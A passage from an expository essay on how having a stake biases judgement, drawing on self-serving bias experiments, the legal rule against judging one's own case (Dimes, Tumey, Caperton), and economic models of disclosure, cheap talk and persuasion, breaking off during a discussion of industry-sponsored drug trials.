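A more specific instruction worked much better. Babcock and colleagues gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing the award. Among the pairs who made no list, the motorcyclist's guess was on average $21,783 higher than the driver's, and nine of 26 pairs failed to settle. Among the pairs who made a list, the average gap was $4,676, one of 23 pairs failed to settle, and legal fees were about half as high.

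This result is encouraging about parties, because the students needed no new evidence to make a fairer estimate. They already had the information but did not use it until someone asked them to. The result also supports Engel and Glöckner's finding that people are biased mainly because they dismiss the evidence against them.

Stark and Milyavsky repeated the exercise with 468 students from 12 law schools, now acting as lawyers for the two sides. Listing weaknesses again reduced the bias in their predictions of the award, but not in their opinions about what would be fair. This is possibly because a prediction can turn out to be wrong, whereas someone who has admitted every weakness in her case can still feel that she deserves the money. Bias was stronger in students with a high *need for closure*, meaning a dislike of ambiguity and a desire for a definite answer. Listing weaknesses improved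 even their predictions.

However, the technique failed when other researchers tried it on practising lawyers with real cases. The researchers suggested that people may resist it more when they are more invested in the outcome, which could make it least effective for those who need it most.

### What people know about themselves

Parties also know things that outsiders don't. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), Simine Vazire compared what people know about themselves with what others know about them. She had 165 people rate their own personalities, and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them. She then gave the 165 people a series of behavioural tests and checked whose ratings best predicted the results.

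In Vazire's study, people were the best judges of their own anxiety and similar traits. Their friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity, and everyone, including strangers, judged talkativeness and similar traits about equally well. Vazire had predicted this pattern from how visible each trait is and how much people want to have it. Anxiety is hard to see from outside, so the person who feels it has an advantage. People badly want to be intelligent, which interferes with how they see themselves, while their friends can judge from what they say and do.

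A person can therefore be the best witness on one question and a poor one on another. Christensen's exhausted resident knows better than anyone how tired he feels. But he might prefer a flattering answer to the question of whether he is still a good doctor in that state, and a colleague who has watched him work may answer it better.

In *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (2014), Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined the results of 22 earlier reviews that compared people's ratings of their own abilities, of many kinds, with their actual performance. The average correlation was 0.29, where 0 would mean that self-ratings were useless for telling who was better and 1 that they were perfect. If ratings and performance both follow the usual bell curve, then when two people rate themselves differently, the one with the higher rating is actually better about 59 percent of the time, compared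 with 50 percent for a coin toss.

A correlation measures whether self-ratings put people in the right order, not how much people overrate themselves. If everyone overrated themselves by the same amount, the correlation would be perfect. The correlation of 0.29 shows that people's opinions of their abilities contain some information, though usually not enough to rely on without a test. Zell and Krizan also found that self-ratings were more accurate when they concerned a specific skill rather than a broad ability, and when the task was simple, familiar and objectively scored.

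### When a stake does the most damage

A stake in the answer biases judgement most when the evidence is ambiguous. The experimenters chose a messy lawsuit with good arguments on both sides because they expected less bias if the facts were simple. The reason, according to Kunda's theory, is that someone who wants a certain conclusion has to find a respectable argument for it, and she will find several in 27 pages of conflicting testimony. If a video had shown the driver going through a red light, the two sides' guesses would presumably have been much closer.

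Discretion has a similar effect, because a party can choose the standard as well as apply it. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides argued from what similar districts paid, but each could choose which districts counted as similar, and tended to choose those that helped its case. Autor notes that the answers may have been tactical and that the study was not an experiment. Still, if both sides had agreed on a list of districts before anyone looked up the salaries, neither could have chosen it to suit the result.

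Feedback can correct a biased judge if it is prompt, frequent and clear, but litigants get very little such feedback. Babcock and colleagues point out that someone would have to go to trial repeatedly, and keep getting less than she expected, before she could see a pattern. Even then she might blame unfair judges. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of about 2,000 civil trials in California, in which 61 percent of plaintiffs and 24 percent of defendants did worse at trial than if they had accepted the other side's offer. Lawyers with more years of experience made these mistakes just as often, so the study provides no evidence that practice alone teaches lawyers to predict better. Litigants in general misjudge their cases less often than these figures suggest, because people who judge well usually settle and never reach a trial.

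The 1995 experiment most directly tested the effect of knowing one's side before seeing the evidence, which is often the hardest condition to change. Babcock and colleagues admit that people who have been in an accident know at once which of them was on the motorcycle. Similarly, an engineer whose bridge has cracked knows it is his, so he can't read the photographs as a stranger would. But he could decide, before the crew removes the supports, how wide a crack would make him close the road.

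## The legal rule against judging one's own case

A court looks at what a judge stands to gain or lose, because it can't measure her bias by randomly assigning her to a side, as the experimenters did with their students. Under the maxim *nemo iudex in causa sua* (no one should be a judge in their own case), she may have to step aside before she has made any mistake.

### From Aristotle to Madison

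In the *Politics*, Aristotle discusses why democrats and oligarchs disagree about justice. Democrats think that people who are equally free deserve equal shares, and oligarchs think that richer people deserve more. Aristotle says that both are judging their own case, and that most people are bad judges where they themselves are concerned. Because he says "most people", his claim allows that some people judge themselves well.

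Roman law made this observation a general rule. Yale (1974), in *Iudex in Propria Causa*, cites an imperial decree of 376 CE that nobody should be his own judge. The Romans seem to have derived the rule from another, that nobody should testify for himself. Modern courts have dropped the ban on testifying for oneself, but a party still can't decide his own case.

The fifteenth-century English lawyer Sir Thomas Littleton described a manor whose lord could seize cattle that strayed onto his land and keep them until their owner paid whatever the lord thought the damage was worth. Orth (2023), in *The Right to an Impartial Judge and "Involuntary Recusal"*, quotes Littleton's objection that the lord could demand a hundred pounds for a halfpenny's damage. The judge Sir Edward Coke later attached the Latin maxim to this passage. The rule also bound the cattle's owner. In *Doctor and Student*, an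 old legal dialogue that Yale mentions, the owner offers enough money and the lord refuses it, but the owner still may not break open the pound and take his cattle home, because he too would then be judging his own case.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gave two reasons for the rule. The first is that we must presume people act for their own benefit, so nobody is fit to arbitrate his own dispute. The second is that even if one party were perfectly fit, fairness would require letting his opponent judge as well, which would leave the dispute unresolved.

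John Locke used the rule to explain why people need governments, as Page explains in *Many Men Are Good Judges in Their Own Case*. Without a government, he thought, everyone would have the right to punish wrongdoers, and victims would punish too harshly out of anger and self-love. But he also thought that people punishing crimes against others would be too lenient, through "negligence, and unconcernedness". Having no stake in a case is therefore not enough to make someone a good judge of it. Locke's remedy was a judge whom the community appoints to apply settled rules.

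James Madison extended the rule to lawmakers in *Federalist* No. 10, one of the essays defending the proposed US Constitution. He wrote that a man's interest "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". The first can occur without the second, since the students in the motorcycle experiments were biased but apparently sincere. Madison thought that a group was even less fit than one man to judge its own case, and that legislative majorities often did so.

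### A canal, a liquor court and an election

In 1831 William Dimes bought a manor in Hertfordshire that the Grand Junction Canal ran through. The canal company had paid a farmer for strips of land there in 1797, but a court ruled in 1838 that the company had never acquired full legal title. Dimes put a bar across the canal and threw many bricks into it. The company sued him and won before the Vice-Chancellor, a senior judge. The Lord Chancellor upheld the decision on appeal. Dimes did not know that the Lord Chancellor owned several thousand pounds' worth of shares in the company.

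In *William Dimes v The Proprietors of the Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed the Lord Chancellor's decree because he held shares in the canal company. It held that the Lord Chancellor's interest did not disqualify the Vice-Chancellor, who ranked below him but did not depend on him. According to Orth, the Lords explained that the rule covered judges who were parties to a case and any judge who had an interest in it, or even appeared to have one.

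Seventy-five years later, American judges had to decide whether $12 was enough to disqualify someone from judging a case. During Prohibition, Ohio let village mayors try people from anywhere in the county for possessing alcohol, without a jury. The mayor of North College Hill convicted a man named Tumey, fined him $100, and received $12 in costs that he would not have received if he had acquitted Tumey. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) records that the mayor made $696.35 from such cases in less than eight months of 1923, in addition to his salary, which is equivalent to about 58 convictions at $12 each.

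The village also had a financial stake. Over the same period it received $4,471.25 from the fines for general use, or about $4 for each of its 1,104 residents. When most of the voters signed a petition against the arrangement, the mayor answered that he would carry on "the Liquor Court" if the village needed the money.

Ohio's lawyers argued that Tumey was clearly guilty and had received the minimum fine. Chief Justice William Howard Taft replied that Tumey had a right to an impartial judge whatever the evidence against him. Taft accepted that some mayors would be honourable enough to ignore $12. His test was whether the arrangement offered "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to forget how much proof a conviction required. English courts had objected to any financial interest, however small, but Taft made an exception for stakes too small to matter, such as one taxpayer's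 share of a city's fines. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court applied his test to a mayor who took no share of the money but whose town depended on it.

The third case involved a much larger sum, none of which went to the judge personally. In 2002 a West Virginia jury awarded $50 million against the A. T. Massey Coal Company. While an appeal was pending, Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, gave $2.5 million to a group campaigning against a justice of the state's highest court and spent another $500,000 supporting the challenger, Brent Benjamin, according to Oxford University Press's *Caperton v. Massey Coal*. The $3 million total was more than all Benjamin's other supporters spent and over three times what his own campaign spent, the law firm Faegre Drinker reported in *Supreme Court Decides Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co*. Benjamin won by fewer than 50,000 votes. He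 then repeatedly refused to step aside from Massey's appeal, and the court threw out the award 3–2, with Benjamin in the majority.

Benjamin wrote that he had no direct financial interest in the case, which seems to be true. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless held in *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), by five votes to four, that he should have stepped aside because the probability of bias was too high. The Court judged the circumstances rather than Benjamin's state of mind. The former English judge Stephen Sedley points out in the London Review of Books article *When Should a Judge Not Be a Judge* that a judge in this position might also try so hard not to favour his supporter that he favours the other side. If so, an onlooker can't correct the verdict by adjusting it against Massey, because she doesn't know which side the judge favoured.

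None of these rulings depended on finding that the judge had actually been swayed. The courts asked how such a position might affect a judge, much as Christensen's tired resident should ask how lack of sleep affects doctors. A disqualified judge may therefore have reached the right verdict.

### Accuracy, fairness and confidence

People defend the rule because interested judges make more mistakes, because letting one side judge is unfair to the other, and because the public won't trust the result. Only the first reason is about reliability. Even if Ohio had found a mayor who would never convict an innocent person, Tumey could still have objected that the state had given him a judge who earned $12 by convicting him.

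A procedure can also be fair without being accurate. In the early rounds of local tennis tournaments, which can't afford enough referees, each player decides whether balls landing on her own side are in or out. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, uses this example to show how two interested judges can partly offset each other. The arrangement satisfies Hobbes's demand that if one party judges, the other should too. It also encourages honesty at first, since a player who cheats can expect her opponent to cheat in return. But Vermeule says that self-serving calls increase near the end of the match, when there is less time to retaliate, even though the players still have equal power.

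Public confidence depends on what people know. American federal judges must step aside when their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned", even if they would have judged well. But the Lord Chancellor's shares could not have reduced Dimes's confidence in him while Dimes did not know about them. If confidence were all that mattered, hiding the shares would have been as good as selling them. Concealing an interest does not make a judgment more accurate, and it prevents the other side from objecting in time.

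### Vermeule's half-truth

Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, calls the maxim "an exaggerated and misleading half-truth". In many places legislators set their own salaries and draw the boundaries of their own districts. Each house of Congress judges its members' elections and qualifications. Government agencies write rules, prosecute people for breaking them and then decide the cases. Vermeule concludes that a critic who objects that an institution is judging its own case must also show that someone else could do the judging and that the change would be an improvement overall.

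Sometimes no disinterested judge is available. In 1816 Justice Joseph Story considered whether the US Supreme Court could overrule state courts on questions of federal law. Opponents feared that federal judges would extend their own power. Story answered that the last word "must rest somewhere", and that if federal judges did not decide the limits of their own authority, state judges would decide the limits of theirs.

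The philosopher Jeremy Waldron generalises this argument. Whoever makes the final decision, he says, judges whether their own view is acceptable, so giving the last word to a court instead of a legislature can't avoid the problem. Vermeule thinks he is basically right. But a judge who only has a view on a case is much less of a party to it than one who has an interest in the outcome. A court that rules on the limits of its own power has something to gain, while a court that rules on a stranger's right to hold a march may have only an opinion. Waldron shows that some self-judgement is unavoidable, but he doesn't show that every final judge is equally compromised.

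In other cases an impartial judge is available but has drawbacks that outweigh the benefit of impartiality. For example, the judge may lack expertise. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the powers of a state medical board that investigated doctors, charged them and then judged the charges. Coke had condemned a similar arrangement in 1610, when London's college of physicians claimed the power to fine or imprison people who practised without its licence. Vermeule argues that strictly separating the jobs of investigating, charging and judging would leave decisions to people who know less. An AI company deciding whether to release its own model could make the same argument.

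The delegates who wrote the US Constitution were mainly concerned with independence when they discussed how to pay members of Congress. Madison thought it would be "indecent" for members to put public money in their own pockets. But if the states paid them, the states could control them. Alexander Hamilton said, "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." Madison suggested fixing salaries in the Constitution, perhaps by linking them to the price of wheat, but most delegates thought a fixed sum was unworkable or would turn voters against the whole plan. They let Congress set its own pay by law. Roger Sherman worried more that members would pay themselves too little than too much, because the public would be watching.

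Vermeule's last consideration is motivation, which he calls "energy". Story thought no outside body would guard a legislature's rights as watchfully as the legislature itself. Locke likewise complained that people are negligent when the case isn't theirs. A party may look harder for a problem that will hurt it if missed, but this is little help when finding the problem would also hurt it.

### When every judge is a party

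Judges sometimes have to hear a case in which they all have a stake. The US Constitution forbids Congress to reduce federal judges' pay while they are in office. If judges sue because they think Congress has done so, the result may affect the pay of every federal judge. The US Supreme Court allows such cases to go ahead under the *rule of necessity*, which lets a judge with a stake in a case decide it when every judge who could hear it also has a stake. English judges recognised the same exception in *Dimes*, giving the example of a lawsuit against all the judges of the only court able to hear it.

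The exception has not always protected judges. Yale cites Chief Justice Holt, who recalled in 1698 that a mayor of Hereford was taken into custody for trying a case in which he was in effect the claimant, even though the town's charter made him its only judge. The exception also did not help the mayor in *Tumey*, because Ohio had other judges who did not share his interest.

Vermeule doubts that the rule is necessary even for judges' pay. Federal courts decline to hear many kinds of case, so they could decline these and leave the judges to seek help from politicians. But if the courts declined, the disputed pay cut would stay in force and Congress, the other party, would have won. Vermeule thinks a better defence of the rule is that it protects judges' independence. If judges could not challenge a pay cut, politicians could use one to punish them for unwelcome rulings.

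Sextus also considered a case in which every possible judge was a party, but he concluded that people should suspend judgement. The two responses are compatible because they address different questions. Sextus was asking what to believe about honey or dreams, which he could leave open indefinitely. A court has to decide who gets the money, and refusing to rule would also settle that. The rule of necessity permits interested judges to rule, but it gives no reason to think they will rule correctly.

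Courts also disqualify far fewer judges than Sextus did, because they don't treat every opinion as grounds for disqualification. A judge who comes to dislike a defendant after hearing the evidence may continue with the trial. The US Supreme Court reasons that she formed that opinion properly, in the course of her job, and may need it to finish the job. If forming an opinion made her a party in the legal sense, no judge could finish a trial.

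### Page's defence of victims as judges

Page argues that some people judge well because they are involved. She defends a form of *restorative justice* in which an offender who has admitted a crime meets the victim, who helps to decide the sentence. Locke expected victims to be vengeful, but Page thinks ordinary trials encourage vengeance, since the victim watches the offender deny everything or bargain for a shorter sentence. In a meeting, the victim can learn why the offender committed the crime and may become more forgiving. The offender can learn, for example, that stealing $50 from an elderly woman's home has left her afraid to live there, which a judge could not tell him with the same force.

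This is a plausible account of how people's attitudes change, but Page admits that the apparent benefits may come partly from self-selection, because only offenders who acknowledge their guilt take part. She also accepts that victims differ in how harsh they are, and that some may not know enough to tell whether a sentence is harsh. One proposal she discusses would give victims upper and lower limits, which would also cap the damage a vengeful victim could do.

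Page's argument depends on a different idea of a good judge. She says that a good judge need not be able to find the sentence that exactly fits the crime. In restorative justice, judging well includes showing emotion and making the offender understand the harm he did. A victim may do this better than anyone else, but that is not evidence that she makes fewer errors. Page's proposal also relies on the offender's own admission to settle whether he committed the crime. This too is a party's judgment of his own case, but it goes against his interest.

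### Good judges or bad alternatives

Most of Vermeule's examples have little to do with whether the party judges well. The delegates let Congress set its own pay because they feared what others would do with that power, which didn't require believing that legislators could judge their own worth accurately. Story's argument about federal and state courts would work equally well if both were severely biased. Tennis players call their own lines because referees are expensive.

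The examples about expertise come closer to a claim about reliability, since someone who knows more can make fewer mistakes. But knowledge also helps a party get what it wants, even when that is the wrong answer. Legislators know their districts better than any outside commission does. They can use that knowledge to keep communities together or, as critics accuse them of doing, to draw themselves safe seats. To show that their expertise outweighs their bias, Vermeule would need to compare their maps with those drawn by people with less at stake, which he doesn't do. He points out that politicians may appoint or dismiss the members of a supposedly independent commission. In 2011 Arizona's governor and senate removed the head of one, whom the governor accused of favouring the Democrats. Such interference weakens the case for commissions without showing that legislators are reliable judges.

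In one of his examples, the party is probably a poor judge. When a litigant asks an American federal judge to step aside for bias, that judge usually decides the request herself. This saves time, and she knows the background of the case. But people who look inward for bias tend to find none, and a higher court will defer considerably to her decision. No court reviews a Supreme Court justice's decision. Benjamin considered the question several times and always reached the same answer.

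Sometimes the best solution is to let the party decide but make one kind of mistake harder. Madison feared that a majority in Congress would expel members of the minority for political reasons, so he persuaded the Constitutional Convention to let each house expel a member only by a two-thirds vote. Gouverneur Morris objected that a few members could then keep in a colleague who deserved to go. Both were right, since a higher threshold prevents some unjust expulsions but also lets some members stay who should be expelled.

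## What an outsider can infer from a party's verdict

A court can replace a judge who has a stake in the case, but people who hear a firm say its own bridge is safe often have no other judge to turn to. They must decide how much to believe the firm. To do so, they can ask how often a party in its position gives that verdict when it is true and how often when it is false.

The *likelihood ratio* combines those two rates. For a verdict of "safe", it is the probability that the judge calls a safe product safe, divided by the probability that the judge calls an unsafe product safe. If the ratio is 1, the verdict carries no information, because the listener was equally likely to hear it whether or not the product was safe. Otherwise she multiplies her earlier odds by the ratio. If she thought a product nine times as likely to be safe as unsafe, and the ratio is 2, she should now think it 18 times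 as likely.

### One verdict from two judges

In an invented example, nine in ten products are safe. An independent judge says "safe" about 98 percent of the safe ones and 20 percent of the unsafe ones. The manufacturer, who is a party, says "safe" about 99.8 percent of the safe ones and 80 percent of the unsafe ones. Suppose each of them judges the same 10,000 products:

| | Independent judge | Manufacturer |
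|---|---|---|
| "Safe" verdicts on the 9,000 safe products | 8,820 | 8,982 |
| "Safe" verdicts on the 1,000 unsafe products | 200 | 800 |
| Chance that a product is safe after a "safe" verdict | 97.8% | 91.8% |
| "Unsafe" verdicts on the 9,000 safe products | 180 | 18 |
| "Unsafe" verdicts on the 1,000 unsafe products | 800 | 200 |
| Chance that a product is unsafe after an "unsafe" verdict | 81.6% | 91.7% |

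A verdict of "safe" from the independent judge has a likelihood ratio of 4.9 and lowers the chance that the product is dangerous from 10 percent to 2.2 percent. The same verdict from the manufacturer has a ratio of about 1.25 and lowers the chance only to 8.2 percent. The calculation is the same whether the manufacturer passes unsafe products because it lies, its stake distorts its judgement, or its tests are poor.

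Milgrom (1981) proved in *Good News and Bad News* that one report is better news than another exactly when its likelihood ratio is higher, whatever the listener believed beforehand. A pessimist and an optimist should therefore agree that "safe" is more reassuring from the independent judge than from the party, even if they still disagree about how safe the product is.

Outsiders seldom know a party's error rates. Suppose a buyer thinks this manufacturer is equally likely to be as strict as the independent judge or as lenient as the table shows. She should average the two sets of rates, which gives a ratio of about 2. After hearing "safe", she should put the chance of danger at about 5 percent.

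### Admissions against interest

An "unsafe" verdict is stronger evidence of danger when it comes from the manufacturer (a likelihood ratio of 100) than when it comes from the independent judge (40). Condemning a product costs the manufacturer sales, so it almost never condemns a safe one. The independent judge raises ten times as many false alarms.

An *admission against interest* is a statement that harms the person who makes it. It carries weight because people seldom have a reason to make one unless it is true. On the morning the bridge fell, FIGG's engineer said that the cracks looked more significant in person than in the photographs. This remark deserved more attention than his assurance that the span was safe, because an engineer defending his design is unlikely to exaggerate its cracks.

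Admissions are convincing because parties are reluctant to make them, but this reluctance also makes them rare. The manufacturer in the table condemns only 200 of its 1,000 unsafe products, so the absence of an admission is weak evidence that a product is safe. An admission must also go against the speaker's interest to be convincing. A contractor's report of cracks doesn't meet this condition if the contractor expects the owner to pay for repairs, because the contractor then gains by finding them.

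A small admission can also help a seller. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a car salesman who tells certain kinds of buyer that a car is not for them. The remaining customers trust him more and will pay more for it. Because this frankness earns him money, it is weaker evidence that he would admit a fault that could drive away all his customers.

### Reading silence as bad news

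Milgrom also asked what a buyer should conclude from the things a seller leaves out. In his model, the seller knows several facts about a product and earns more if the buyer buys more. The seller may withhold facts or state them vaguely but can't say anything false, perhaps because the buyer can check or the law punishes false advertising.

Suppose that products have safety grades from 1 to 5, all equally common, and that buyers pay according to the grade they expect.

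1. If every seller keeps quiet, buyers expect the average grade, 3.
2. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 can get a better price by proving their grade, so they do.
3. Buyers now expect a silent seller to have a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2. Sellers with a 3 therefore speak up.
4. That leaves the 1s and 2s, with an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 speak up as well.
5. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by speaking, and their silence gives them away.

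Economists call this *unravelling*. Vague claims don't help the seller either. If he says his product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer assumes it only just meets it.

In Milgrom's general proof, the salesman can always reveal everything, so any other report he chooses must leave the buyer at least as optimistic as the full facts would. But a buyer who understands his strategy is right on average, so she can't be too optimistic in some cases without being too pessimistic in others. Since she is never too pessimistic, her estimate is always what it would have been if he had told her everything.

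Real markets often violate the assumptions behind this result. If they didn't, outsiders could learn everything from what a party chose to reveal, and its interest would hardly matter. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions, including free disclosure, sellers who know their own quality, and buyers who draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence.

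In the example with five grades, suppose proving a grade costs a seller the value of 0.7 of a grade. A seller with a 2 would keep quiet, because raising the buyer's estimate from 1.5 to 2 is worth less than that. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, show that full disclosure is still possible despite such costs, especially if extreme results are fairly common or the cost varies. But in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), where the seller's secret is how old its information is, any cost of certification prevents full disclosure, and only sellers with fresh information certify it.

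Silence is also hard to interpret if the seller may not know the answer. If half the sellers had never tested their products, buyers would expect a silent seller's grade to be about 2.6. Sellers who knew they had a 1 or a 2 could then stay silent, and buyers could not tell them from sellers who had never tested. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes the general point that unravelling breaks down when listeners are unsure what the speaker knows. A party may also prefer not to find out. Dranove and Jin note that a drug company that must publish every finding about side effects might do fewer studies of them.

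Competitors don't always expose each other. Dranove and Jin explain that even the makers of less harmful cigarettes were reluctant to discuss long-term harm, because doing so could put people off smoking altogether.

Buyers may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which people with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the people on the other side were not suspicious enough when information was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. Those who withheld more did so because they expected the other side to be too trusting, and their expectations were accurate on average.

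### When talk costs nothing

Unlike Milgrom's salesman, who can't lie, many parties can make claims that no one can check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a speaker in this position who faces no penalty for lying. They found that he can still convey something if his interests are close enough to the listener's. He divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range contains the truth.

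Suppose a cracked bridge needs to close for between 0 and 100 days, with every length equally likely. The firm that designed the bridge knows how long it needs to close. The official in charge of the road wants to close it for exactly that long, but the firm wants the closure to be ten days shorter.

The official can't rely on an exact figure from the firm. If he believed it, the firm would subtract ten days from the truth. If he added ten back, it would subtract twenty, and so on. But he can rely on a rough message of "long" or "short". "Long" means more than 70 days, so he closes the bridge for 85, the middle of that range. "Short" means fewer than 70, so he closes it for 35. If the bridge needs exactly 70 days, the firm wants 60, which is equally far from 85 and 35, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. If the bridge needs more than 70 days, the firm prefers the 85-day closure, and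 if it needs fewer, the 35-day closure, so it has no reason to lie.

The firm's messages get vaguer as the two sides' interests diverge. If the firm wanted the closure to be only one day shorter than the right length, its messages could distinguish up to seven ranges. With a difference of five days they could distinguish only three, and with 25 days or more they would carry no information. "Long," the message the firm would rather not send, is also the more precise one. It narrows the answer to a range of 30 days, while "short" leaves a range of 70.

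According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker can reveal everything when speaker and listener want exactly the same thing, but talk achieves nothing when their interests are directly opposed. Talk also achieves nothing for a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. In an example from *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024), 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge ignores everything such a prosecutor says and acquits everyone.

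### An honest investigation that convicts the innocent

Kamenica and Gentzkow let this prosecutor choose how to investigate. The judge knows what he chose, and he must report the result truthfully. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

With no investigation, she would acquit everyone. With a perfect one, she would convict the guilty 30 percent. The prosecutor can do better than that:

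1. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent.
2. He designs an investigation that points to all 30 guilty defendants and to three-sevenths of the innocent ones, who make up another 30.
3. Anyone it points to is therefore as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the judge convicts all 60.
4. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

Sixty is the most he can achieve. If the investigation incriminated more innocent people, fewer than half of those incriminated would be guilty, and the judge would acquit them all. Guilty defendants are seven-thirds as likely as innocent ones to get an incriminating result, and this likelihood ratio is just enough to turn 3 to 7 odds of guilt into even odds.

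The judge understands all this, but the prosecutor's investigation doesn't make her any more accurate. She would have been right in 70 cases out of 100 if she had acquitted everyone. She is still right in 70 after the investigation, because she convicts the 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones. Her 30 errors are now wrongful convictions instead of wrongful acquittals.

A stricter standard of proof would limit the prosecutor. If the judge needed to be 90 percent sure, the investigation could implicate only about three innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones, so he would get about 33 convictions. Even a little evidence from elsewhere would also help the judge, since she is exactly undecided about each of the original 60. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) adds that she can do better if she has to judge the investigation's accuracy from a limited sample of results, because that small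 uncertainty leads the prosecutor to provide more information than he would if she knew the exact error rates.

### Choosing the test, the stopping point and the results

American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland*. The prosecutor in this model could obey that rule perfectly and still have an advantage, because he decides what evidence will exist when he chooses whom to summon, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert. A company that tests its own product makes similar choices.

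He could also get his 60 convictions just by choosing when to stop gathering evidence. Suppose he gathers it in small pieces and shows the judge every one. He stops as soon as she thinks guilt is 50 percent likely, and otherwise continues until she is certain of innocence. She starts at 30 percent, and because she reasons correctly, her final estimates must also average 30 percent. Each ends at either 50 percent or zero, so 60 out of 100 must end at 50 percent.

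An outsider who gets only a summary can be misled more easily. Suppose a product has a 50 percent chance of passing a certain test. After ten tests, there is a 38 percent chance that it has passed more often than it failed. If the manufacturer can stop early, as soon as passes outnumber failures, there is a 75 percent chance that it can truthfully report more passes than failures. The same worry arises if an AI developer retrains a model until it passes the developer's own tests.

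Selecting results after testing can be even more misleading. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and found that the seller shows her the most favourable ones. Suppose that a good product passes each test 90 percent of the time and a bad one 50 percent. If the buyer picks three tests in advance, the good product has a 73 percent chance of passing all three and the bad one 12.5 percent, a ratio of nearly 6. If the seller instead runs ten tests and shows her the best three, the good product will almost certainly have three passes, but the bad one will too about 95 percent of the time, so the ratio falls below 1.1. Milgrom's buyer allows for this by assuming that the hidden results are no better than the worst one she has seen, but a buyer who thinks there were only three tests can't, because she doesn't know that any results are hidden.

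Selection can also be useful. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) shows that firms and customers can both benefit when a firm uses what it knows about its customers to choose what to tell them.

One remedy is to make the party announce its test in advance. Major medical journals won't consider a randomised drug trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Registration makes it harder to change the plan once results come in, but the party still chooses the plan, and Kamenica and Gentzkow cite registration as a case that fits their model. In their courtroom example, the prosecutor wins no convictions if he only talks, but he gets 60 percent of defendants convicted if he commits to an honest investigation of his own design. The judge is right 70 percent of the time either way, and would gain far more from choosing the investigation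 herself.

### When reputation and penalties help

Wanting customers to believe it in the future can keep a firm honest today if it expects to lose more from a false verdict than it gains. Suppose a manufacturer would make $1 million by passing an unsafe product and lose $5 million in later sales if anyone found out. Concern for its reputation will deter it only if it thinks the chance of discovery is more than one in five.

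Repeated dealings therefore work best when people buy often, faults appear quickly and customers can tell what caused them. Dranove and Jin point out that a driver may not know why her brakes wore out early, and that few people have open-heart surgery often enough to learn from experience. A fault in a bridge may go unnoticed until the bridge collapses and injures or kills people.

A party with a good reputation can also gain by exploiting it. Dranove and Jin describe a model in which certifiers are accurate at first and later exploit the trust they have earned, because the public takes a long time to distinguish manipulation from honest mistakes. In another model they discuss, credit-rating agencies are more likely to inflate their ratings when more investors take those ratings at face value. The time left matters too, as with the tennis players who made more self-serving calls near the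 end of a match.

The effect of a penalty depends on its size and on what it punishes. *Regulating Product Communication* finds that low fines for false claims are worse than none, and that high fines improve overall welfare only if telling the truth is fairly cheap. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) reports Dye's finding that sellers may disclose less when they must pay larger damages for withholding information, because buyers who expect compensation are less cautious about silent sellers, which makes silence more profitable. In a later model by Schantl and Wagenhofer, silence can also damage the seller's reputation. Sellers with the worst news then reveal it, but those with moderately bad news may still hide it.

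A party can also offer to pay if its verdict proves wrong, as manufacturers do with warranties. A warranty costs less to offer on a sound product, so the offer is some evidence of quality. But Dranove and Jin note that warranties often cover only narrow problems, such as complete failure, and are uncommon for professional services, whose quality customers find hard to judge even afterwards. A warranty also gives little assurance if the possible harm far exceeds what the firm could pay.

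Penalties for lying don't apply to a party that misleads people through its choice of tests. The prosecutor reported every result truthfully, so even a very large fine for false statements would not have prevented any of his 30 wrongful convictions.

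## Conflicts of interest in research, auditing and certification

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) reports that a late-stage clinical trial costs about $35 million on average and that drug companies fund an estimated 70 percent of trials. The company that hopes to sell a drug therefore often decides how to test it. That choice may influence what people conclude about the drug, even if the company reports every result truthfully.

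### Sponsored drug trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturers' studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funders. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 in every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would. The manufacturers' studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). For harmful side effects the ratio was 1.37, but it came from only four papers, and its confidence interval (0.64 to 2.93) is too wide to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

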